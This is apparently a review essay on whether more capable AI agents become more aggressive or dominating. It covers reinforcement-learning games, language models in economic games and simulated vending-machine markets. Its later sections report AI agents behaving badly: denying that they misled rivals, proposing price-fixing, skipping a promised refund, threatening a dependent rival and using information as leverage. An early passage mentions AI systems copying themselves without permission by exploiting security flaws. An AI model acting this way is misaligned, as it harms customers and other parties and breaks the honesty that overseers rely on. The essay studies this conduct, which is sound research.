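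Boudry replied that they had overstated how close this danger was. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It added that AI systems have already copied themselves without permission by exploiting security flaws, but accepted that this is not yet a result of evolution. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) called the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but said regulators need measurable signs that a system is moving from one to the other.

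In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected for behaviour without understanding the genes behind it. He supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can replicate themselves. His deeper objection is that current AI systems have no interests of their own. A gene "benefits" from deception because it leaves more copies, but a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone, so he thinks it only appears to deceive.

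Chicken Coop suggests that this distinction may matter less in practice than Boudry thinks. Its agents had no interests in his sense, since their survival did not depend on their rank, but a subordinate that challenged a dominant agent still lost 10 points. They were also thoroughly domesticated, because Rachum and colleagues decided which agents existed, what rewards they received and when training stopped. The researchers wanted a hierarchy and chose a game that rewards one. Developers who don't want dominance can choose other rewards, but first they have to notice which of their rewards favour it. That is easy in a game with four payoffs, but much harder when agents do open-ended work alongside each other.

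## Whether greater learning capacity makes trained agents more aggressive

In the most direct early test of whether more capable learners are more aggressive, Leibo and colleagues (2017) trained agents with neural networks of two sizes in two simple games. The larger network made agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself.

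Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and finds itself in situation *s*′. Training then moves the estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

*r* + γ × (the highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) among the next actions *a*′)

The agent mostly chooses the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes acts at random to explore.

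Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps, then measured aggression by how often the agents fired the beam while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit put the victim out of the game for longer. They call the length of this absence the "cost of conflict", but a longer absence also gives the attacker more time alone with the apples. Agents fired much less when apples were plentiful.

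The most and least aggressive agents then played each other, and their scores usually formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. When two aggressive agents met, each scored higher than a peaceful agent did against an aggressive one, because they took turns removing each other and each got some time alone.

In Wolfpack, the two agents are wolves chasing prey. If one wolf touches the prey while the other is close by, each gets a larger reward than a lone wolf would. Wolves hunted together more when this bonus was larger and when a partner could be farther away and still share the capture. Some pairs met before chasing the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

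### Three changes to the agents

Leibo and colleagues then kept the games the same and changed the agents. They counted firing the beam as defection in Gathering and capturing prey alone as defection in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Value future rewards more | More beam use | More lone captures |
| Learn from a larger store of experience | Less beam use | Fewer lone captures |
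| Have a larger network | More beam use | Fewer lone captures |

Valuing the future more makes aggression worthwhile in Gathering because the benefit comes later. Suppose an agent misses one apple now by stopping to aim, but gets two extra apples 30 steps later. With γ at 0.99, the later apples are worth about 1.5 apples now, so attacking is worthwhile. With γ at 0.9, they are worth less than 0.1. Even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful, because they could not have collected them all alone. The Wolfpack result is harder to explain, since waiting for a partner also means giving up time now for a larger reward later.

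The store of experience holds the recent steps an agent learns from, either 100,000 or a million. A larger store contains more examples of how the other agent behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that these examples help agents in Gathering more with dodging the beam than with aiming it, and help wolves coordinate.

They explain the effect of network size by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it must line up with a moving target to attack. In Wolfpack, cooperation is harder because a wolf has to keep track of its partner as well as the prey. On this account, a larger network makes an agent better at whichever behaviour is more complex, and the agent uses that behaviour if it brings more reward.

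This is a good explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. Larger networks may also collect apples faster, and the resulting scarcity would increase aggression. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving agents a beam that aims itself. If small networks are less aggressive because they have trouble aiming, this should make them about as aggressive as large ones.

### What the result says about a drive to dominate

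*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a summary for a wider audience, adds that agents with larger networks used the beam more at every level of scarcity tested. That result alone is compatible with the motive explanation. Wolfpack favours the incentive explanation, because the larger network made agents cooperate more in that game. But it doesn't rule out a motive to dominate, because the wolves can't attack each other, and a wolf that hunts alone gives up a bonus without gaining any control over its partner.

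The beam-use rate doesn't measure dominance either. Two agents that keep removing each other both have high rates, but neither yields to the other. The rate also includes shots that miss and, during training, shots fired at random. Even at the end of training, agents took one action in ten at random, and the beam was one of eight actions, so an agent that never chose the beam would still have fired it on about 1.25% of steps.

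The study had only two players per game and compared only two network sizes. The standard network had two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by today's standards. The results may not extend to much larger systems, which can learn both the simple and the complex behaviour easily. If the effect occurs because the complex behaviour is harder to learn, it should disappear once both networks are large enough to learn either one.

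### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the network-size experiment. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) is the closest follow-up and used another game with apples and a beam. It compared networks with one hidden layer of 5 units to networks with two layers of 32, but it measured what each kind of player earned as the mix of players changed, not how often each kind attacked. It also found that the group used up its apples faster when nobody had a beam. Aggression can therefore help preserve a shared resource, probably because agents that are out of the game can't eat.

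Later researchers have mostly varied factors other than network size. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared networks of 64 and 128 units, but only to choose a setting, and preferred 128 because the results were more consistent. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers nine games for studying social dilemmas and uses them to compare learning algorithms and ways of sharing rewards. Neither Gathering nor Wolfpack is among them, but one game lets agents mine iron alone or cooperate to mine more valuable gold. The software trains agents at least 50 times faster than an older suite of such games, so testing many network sizes should now take fairly little computing time.

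Some independent evidence suggests that the difficulty of cooperating matters. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, kept the learning method and payoffs fixed and made cooperation harder. Their agents played a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Catching the stag together earned 25 points each, eating a plant earned 2, and meeting the stag alone lost 1. In three of eight versions, pairs settled almost entirely on eating plants, and in all three the stag moved at random instead of approaching the nearest agent.

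The payoffs alone can't explain this. If hunters always reached the stag, hunting would be the better choice whenever the partner hunted more than about 12% of the time. The agents probably failed to learn to meet at a moving target. But agents in a fourth version with a randomly moving stag did learn to hunt, so random movement doesn't always prevent cooperation.

### Agents that anticipate how others learn

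A larger network helps an agent respond to its rival's current behaviour. A more sophisticated learner can also account for its rival's learning and influence what the rival learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and they use the term "naive learner" for an agent that ignores other agents' learning.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ the total reward agent 1 expects. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to increase *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to increase

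*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change a naive opponent would make at its next learning step. Because Δθ₂ depends on how agent 1 behaves, agent 1 can learn to behave in ways that steer it.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If we add 2 to all their payoffs, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other agent 2, so each gets 1 point per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Pairs of naive learners nearly always ended up defecting. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

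LOLA looks only one learning step ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, developed a method called M-FOS that learns to influence an opponent over 100 learning steps. These are the average scores per round from their tournament, again with 2 added:

| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
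| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner gained from meeting LOLA, although LOLA gained more. It did worse against M-FOS than it would have if both had always defected. M-FOS first rewarded it for cooperating, then repeatedly switched between exploiting its cooperation and defecting, and the naive learner adapted too slowly to protect itself. M-FOS's result against LOLA is less certain, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score. With the other training method, M-FOS and LOLA both scored close to 1.

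### How extortion works

M-FOS also learned a strategy close to extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson had discovered mathematically in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation its opponent's best response but keeps most of the gains. For example, an extortioner might never cooperate after its opponent defects, and cooperate five times in seven after its opponent cooperates. Each time the opponent cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back an average of 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 0.43 per round, while the extortioner earns about 1.29, three times as much.

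Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against an opponent that always found its best response. M-FOS scored 1.29 on average, the same as the extortioner in this example. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects unexpected results from AI research, the researchers were surprised by this result and by LOLA's discovery of tit-for-tat.

Extortion resembles dominance more than firing a beam does, because one agent keeps making concessions to the other. It is also good evidence for the incentive explanation, because a better learning method gave M-FOS a larger share at its opponent's expense even though the rewards stayed the same and included nothing for controlling anyone.

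But the better learner doesn't always get the outcome it seeks. Lu and colleagues also used a version of Chicken in which an agent that goes straight while the other swerves takes 1 point from it, and both lose 100 if they crash. LOLA quickly learned to go straight so that its opponent would learn to swerve. This won it 0.94 points per round against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as "arrogant" because it assumes that it can shape its opponent without being shaped in return.

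Although M-FOS could look further ahead than LOLA, it usually gave way to LOLA in Chicken and lost 0.94 per round. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its starting policy instead of using a random one, it averaged a gain of 0.5. Committing early to an aggressive policy therefore mattered more than foresight.

### When mutual extortion becomes cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to extort naive learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When two of these extortioners then played and learned together, both became cooperative.

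The example above shows why. An extortioner rewards its opponent for cooperating, even when the opponent is another extortioner. If both cooperate only five times in seven after the other cooperates, they soon stop cooperating and earn nothing. Each can do better by cooperating more often, because every point it gives up by cooperating earns it about 1.43 in return. If both keep making this change, they end up playing tit-for-tat.

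Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. Without naive learners to observe, these agents could not find out how their own behaviour changes what others learn.

Meulemans and colleagues also varied how many of the opponent's learning steps LOLA anticipated. Pairs that looked a few steps ahead cooperated, while pairs that looked many steps ahead, up to 20, did badly because each tried to extort the other. This is a rare case in which increasing an agent's foresight within one method led to more extortion. But the extra foresight was partly mistaken, because each LOLA agent predicted the behaviour of a naive opponent when it was facing another LOLA agent.

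Their other experiment, in a game called CleanUp-lite, also measured aggression. Two agents collect apples, which grow faster if someone cleans a nearby river, and each agent can freeze the other with a beam. Learning-aware agents got naive ones to do more of the cleaning and fire less often. When learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group and then played each other, they fired even less and shared the cleaning more fairly. So more sophisticated learning reduced aggression in this game, whereas a larger network had increased it in Gathering. In CleanUp-lite, a frozen agent can't clean the river, so each agent has more reason to keep the other active.

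Agents can become capable of extortion without a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used networks that can adapt to an opponent during a 100-round game, based only on the opponent's moves so far. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against opponents with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents learned to cooperate with each other.

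To find out why, Weis and colleagues trained one agent only against fixed strategies, so that it learned to adapt quickly, and then stopped its training. A new agent learned to extort it. The first agent's ability to adapt had made it easier to exploit, because an opponent could steer it. When two agents trained as extortioners played each other, they moved towards cooperation, as Meulemans and colleagues had found.

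Without the fixed opponents, the agents defected. They also defected when Weis and colleagues told them at the start what kind of opponent they faced, because they no longer needed to learn how to adapt. Better information about opponents also made the outcome less equal in Chicken Coop, but for a different reason. There, recognising opponents led to clearer dominance.

Almost all of this work uses very simple two-player games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that language-model agents can also shape each other's learning, both to exploit each other and to cooperate.

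### Aggression in larger simulated societies

In larger simulations, aggression still depends heavily on how effective attacks are. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) placed agents in a world of 256 by 256 cells where they could eat or attack. At full strength, one attack killed any agent within reach. When the researchers halved the damage, agents attacked much less often and a smaller share of attacks killed. Populations grew larger, and agents spent more time looking for food. Halving the damage again made little difference.

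Agents can also learn to avoid fights that bring them little. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) gave agents a mechanism for adjusting how much they trust others, but rewarded each one only for the resources it collected. Over 30 runs, these agents fought over resources less than agents without the mechanism and left more on the map. Like the learning-aware agents in CleanUp-lite, they became less aggressive without any reward for helping others.

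Better social information does not always have this effect. In *Revisiting the Evolution of Cooperation in Complex Societies*, Skaggs and Crandall (2026) studied a game in which players divide tokens between helping others, attacking them and protecting themselves. They varied how much players could observe and calculated which strategies would spread in a population because they did well.

When players saw only how the whole society behaved, the winning strategy was to keep all one's tokens. When they could remember how each individual had treated them, cooperation became stable, but so did a "parasite" strategy of attacking a victim until it was too weak to be worth attacking, then moving on. Parasites settled at 30% to 40% of the population. When players could also see how others treated each other, most cooperated, but under some social norms players still gained by occasionally attacking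 weaker ones. Societies dominated by such exploiters were often the most productive.

This model is closer to the competition explanation, because strategies spread by outperforming others. Populations that began without parasites became cooperative, so selection did not always produce aggression. But Skaggs and Crandall wrote the strategies themselves, including the parasite, and no player learned during its lifetime. The model therefore shows that aggression can survive among well-informed players, but it does not show that players would discover aggression if they became better learners.

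## Reasoning ability and self-interest in language models playing economic games

Agents such as those in Gathering learned from the rewards of a single game. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, has already learned from a large amount of human writing before it plays. Researchers describe the rules to it in words and ask what it will do. They usually don't use the points it earns to train it, so its choices depend on its earlier training and on the instructions. Many recent models are "reasoning models", which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before answering. Several studies have examined whether this makes them more selfish.

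### The public goods game

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and can put any number into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four. Each player ends up with 40 tokens if everyone gives everything, and 20 if nobody gives anything. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends up with 50 and the others with 30 each.

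In general, a player who starts with *e* tokens and gives *c* of them receives

(*e* − *c*) + α × (total given by all players)/*N*

where *N* is the number of players and α is the factor that multiplies the pot. Each token a player gives costs 1 and brings back α/*N*, which is half a token in this example. If α is less than *N*, a player earns more by keeping each token, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore for everyone to free-ride, although the group does best if everyone gives (as long as α is above 1). A fixed number of rounds doesn't change this for purely self-interested players. They have no reason to give in the last round, so they have nothing to protect by giving in the round before, and so on back to the start.

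### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and α set to 1.6. At the start of each round, every agent chose between two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members could afterwards spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent either added one to another member's payoff or took away three. The prompt explained the rules but set no goal, and the agents' labels changed every round, so none could build a reputation.

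| Model | Reasoning model? | Share of tokens given | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 74% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 72% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | No | 69% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 63% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 55% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 46% | 43% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 46% | 48% |
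| o1-mini | Yes | 27% | 28% |

Meta made Llama, the Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI made the others. People in the experiment that inspired this one gave about 92%.

The models followed four patterns over time that the averages don't show. All the models without reasoning training became more cooperative, while only o1-mini became steadily less cooperative. One of its agents joined the group with sanctions in the first round, lost tokens to punishment, then moved to the other group and gave nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about half its tokens whatever happened, which looks more like following a fixed rule than calculated selfishness. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort went back and forth between giving and free-riding.

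o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more, which is evidence against reasoning itself causing the low contributions, but weak evidence because the high-effort setting had only one run. The extra giving didn't make the group better off. Its agents averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had given anything, probably because they punished each other so much.

### Thinking before giving

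*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides more direct evidence that reasoning reduces giving. GPT-4o played a single round of the four-player game with a doubled pot, and could give either everything or nothing. It gave everything in 96% of 100 trials, but in only 33% when it had to work through the decision in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced giving, by 58%.

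However, the steps were not entirely neutral. GPT-4o wrote them itself from the description of the game, and in the one example that Li and Shirado describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty "and ensure self-interest", which would naturally lead the model to keep its tokens.

Li and Shirado then compared ready-made models. OpenAI's o1 gave 20% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave every time, but its reasoning version gave 2% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, giving 99% of the time without extended reasoning and 93% with it.

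Selfish models could also make others less cooperative. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents by free-riding, and the GPT-4o agents gradually gave less. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740.

Li and Shirado also tested whether models would pay to punish someone who had treated a third player unfairly. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time and o1 59%. They conclude that o1 withdraws from helping others, whether by giving or by enforcing fairness, but doesn't attack them. Reasoning had mixed effects on punishment in the DeepSeek and Claude models.

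### When restraint pays

GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, gave almost the opposite result. Agents fished from a shared lake, and only the strongest models of the time could keep it from collapsing. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes, the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 units remain. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each indefinitely. If each tries to take 11, the stock after regrowth falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and they empty the lake in the fourth month.

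*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) attributes most failures in GovSim to agents not working out the long-term consequences of a catch. Piatti and colleagues found that it helped to tell each agent what would happen if everyone took the same amount it was about to take.

These results are compatible with the public goods results, because the incentive explanation predicts both. A selfish player that calculates better will keep its tokens in a single round of the public goods game, but it will take less from the lake, because an empty lake leaves nothing for anyone.

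### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had no selfish reason to withhold help. Ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task needed four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept a copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

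A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted immediately completed about 204 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, performance had almost no correlation (0.16) with general capability, measured by people's ratings of the models' answers in a public comparison. With so few models, this doesn't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

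Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from incompetence. When the system answered every request automatically, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all reached more than 90% of the maximum, so they could do the work. When the system sent the requests automatically and left the answers to the agents, all three fell below 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%. o3 and o3-mini were about equally unhelpful in this test, even though o3 did much worse in the ordinary game. Automating the requests may itself have changed the models' behaviour, because o3-mini had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game.

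Some of o3's written reasoning resembles a bid for power. In about 39% of its private notes, o3 mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. The leverage was useless here, since the other agents could have helped o3 without losing anything. But a small payment for sharing, a tenth of the value of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. This suggests that o3 bargained out of mistaken habit more than a strong desire for power over the other agents.

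### Newer models

Models newer than the reasoning models in the 2025 studies don't follow a single trend. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

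Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models were becoming more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain both trends.

The strongest models played only against fixed strategies, some of which always defected, while the cheaper models also played each other. A low cooperation rate in these figures may therefore just mean that a model was defending itself. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected, much like tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case.

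de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52% and 57% of the time, compared with 57% for the older Claude 3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The newer models distinguished sharply between partners, cooperating 91% of the time with a generous one and 18% with an extortionate one. In the last round against a generous partner, when it was too late for retaliation, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

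Even newer models free-ride in some settings. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a game where six agents must fill a common pool to a target. Most models gave less when more of their partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which gives generously. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped once the pool reached the target, which is sensible because giving more would be wasteful, but GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start.

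### What lowers giving

The best way to isolate reasoning is to change how much a single model reasons. The studies above contain five such comparisons:

| Model | Game | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One-round public goods | 96% | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One-round public goods | 99% | 93% |
| o3-mini | Repeated public goods | 46% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Repeated dilemmas | 28.5% | 26.5% |
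| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Repeated dilemmas | 39–40% | 39–40% |

Only GPT-4o shows a large fall, so reasoning before answering can make a model more selfish but often makes little difference. Comparing different models is less informative. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* reports that Qwen2.5-7B, which it describes as the better reasoner, free-rode more than Llama3-8B. But these two small models come from different companies and differ in far more than reasoning.

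Reinforcement-learning training could make models selfish even when they answer without reasoning. None of these studies tested this properly by training one model in two different ways. The closest comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from the same base. In Li and Shirado's game, V3 gave 23% of the time and R1 never gave. De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. Older models cooperated in about 60% of rounds and newer ones in all of them, and the newer ones still did better than the older ones when their reasoning was limited. This is some evidence that training matters apart from reasoning at the time of the answer, though it concerns how well models understand the game rather than how selfish they are.

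The harmony game also shows that failing to cooperate isn't always selfish. The older models gave up points by not cooperating, apparently because they copied their partner or misread the game.

The instructions given to models also affect how they play. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four one-round dilemmas. All the models except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so with or without reasoning, and Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because companies now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer directly. A simpler explanation is that defecting is the correct way to follow the instruction. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the models would do without that instruction, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not give.

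Models may also defect partly because they recognise these games from textbooks, which explain why a rational player defects. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a story about a community project. o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46% of its choices, while Llama-3.3-70B still gave 94%. This was a single run, but it suggests that recognising the game explains only part of o1-mini's behaviour.

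Even Llama's cooperation depends on the setting. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model cooperated in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when it answered without explicit reasoning. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14% of the time after its opponent cooperated and, oddly, 22% after its opponent defected. A single game therefore can't establish how selfish a model is.

### Contracts and mediators

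Tewolde and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which rules would make cooperation worthwhile for selfish models. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects against a cooperator give that player 2 points. Each player now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so both do better by cooperating.

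A mediator works without payments. Players can let it choose for them, knowing beforehand that it will cooperate if both delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and if both players delegate, each earns 2 points.

The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on them. Tewolde and colleagues measured results on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). Without any special rule, the average over the four games was 7%. Contracts raised it to 80%, mediators to 70% and repeated play with the same partner to 59%. Showing players their new partners' records raised it to only 23–32%.

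The more capable models benefited most from mediators. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 scored between 76% and 87% on this scale, while GPT-4o, the most cooperative model without special rules, scored 24%. Models that cooperated under the new rules mostly gave their own gain as the reason. The models that defected when it earned them a higher payoff also cooperated when the rules made that more profitable, as the incentive explanation predicts.

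Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models score best. The more cooperative models died out without special rules, and the average fell to 2%. The average rose to at least 99% with contracts, mediators or repeated play, so competition between models doesn't always favour selfish ones.

Information about the other players can also encourage cooperation, but less reliably. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar their partners were to them. An agent facing a near-copy of itself has reason to expect both to make the same choice, which favours cooperating. The information helped least in the public goods game, where only Gemini cooperated at high rates, and only once the similarity reached 60%.

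### Keeping tokens and controlling others

Low contributions show self-interest, not a wish to control others. A free-rider keeps its own tokens and benefits from other players' contributions, but it neither forces anyone to yield nor gains any say over what they do next. Selfishness in these games also doesn't seem to carry over to bargaining. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the dilemmas didn't demand a smaller share when negotiating.

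Borah comes closest to measuring both self-interest and the use of power. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds, and whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to $120. In one version all four are equals, and in another one is a king, who moves last and can take everything left. Most models preserved the pool as equals, but many didn't when one agent was king. GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B preserved it in all five runs as equals and in none with a king. GPT-4o preserved it in all five runs of both versions.

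Much of this behavior didn't even serve the player's own interest. A player earns a third of each dollar it takes and a quarter of each dollar left in the pool. If the other three players always take $60 between them, a king who takes the remaining $60 at once earns $20 and ends the game. A king who leaves it earns $15 in each of the first 11 rounds and can still take everything in the last round, for a total of $185. In the runs where the pool survived, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 followed a similar strategy, taking little until the final round. But the king played by GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left in the first round and destroyed the pool, even though the same model chose the sustainable strategy more than 90% of the time when Borah asked about it in a separate quiz.

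The kings may not be the only reason the pools ran out. When Borah limited how much the leader could take, GPT-5's leader took about 37% of what remained and the pool survived. GPT-5's king took the same share on average, but the pool lasted fewer than four rounds, so the king's subjects may also have taken more.

Borah gave the king its power, so the experiment shows how models use power but not whether they seek it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions, where members could influence each other's payoffs. Except for GPT-4o-mini, the models that gave the most almost always chose that group, while o1-mini usually avoided it. When explaining their choice, the cooperative models mentioned gaining or keeping control of the game 69% of the time, compared with 30% for o1-mini. Llama-3.3-70B used its influence almost entirely to reward others,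 giving about 17 reward tokens for each punishment token. In this experiment, the models that most often sought influence over others were also among the least selfish.

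## Rival language-model agents in simulated markets and shared software

In 2026 several tests gave language models more freedom than a public goods game, in which a player can do little except give tokens or keep them. An agent that runs a business, for example, can fix prices with its rivals, lie to them or gain control of the goods they sell. Some of the tests used simulated markets, and others used software projects that several agents shared.

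### A year of selling drinks and snacks

The best-documented market is Vending-Bench, which the AI-testing company Andon Labs created. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The model negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. It also orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

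In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines in the same place. The models can email each other and trade goods, and customers almost always buy from the cheapest seller.

The solo instructions tell the model that only its bank balance counts and that it should "do what it takes to maximize profits". Anthropic calls this wording an unusually direct invitation to single-minded behaviour. The Arena's instructions go further, warning that all but the most profitable agents will be shut down after the year, according to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's work for Anthropic.

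These instructions limit what we can learn from the Arena. Almost any gain in power helps an agent make more money, and its rivals' losses help it survive, because only the most profitable agents do. An agent that tries to control its rivals may therefore only be trying to follow its instructions. The Arena is more useful for comparing models, because they all face the same incentives.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

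Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and set a record in the solo test. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives its average balance as $8,018, compared with $5,478 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3.

Anthropic reported in the system card it published with Opus 4.6 that the model also took concerning actions more often than earlier models. Opus 4.6 told one rival that it and another seller charged $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and asked the rival to charge similar prices. It promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then reasoned that it could skip the payment. Futurism adds that the model sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. It also sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

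Most of this behavior is not dominance. In a cartel, rivals cooperate at their customers' expense, and none has to yield to another. Sending a rival to an expensive supplier weakens the rival but gives the sender no control over what it does next.

Anthropic announced two more models in April, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Andon Labs tested an early version of Mythos Preview in the Arena and found it "substantially more aggressive" than Opus 4.6. *Andon Labs* reports that the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. It also knowingly kept a duplicate shipment that the supplier hadn't billed it for. Anthropic's tests suggested that the final version would behave at least slightly better, but Andon Labs did not get to test it.

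The threat to cut off supplies is the closest thing to dominance in these simulations. Suppose the wholesaler earns $5 a day from selling to its rival, and the rival earns $20 a day from reselling the goods. If the wholesaler stops selling, it loses $5 a day and the rival loses $20, and some of the rival's customers will buy from the wholesaler's machine instead. The threat is cheap to carry out, so a rival with no other supplier has good reason to give way.

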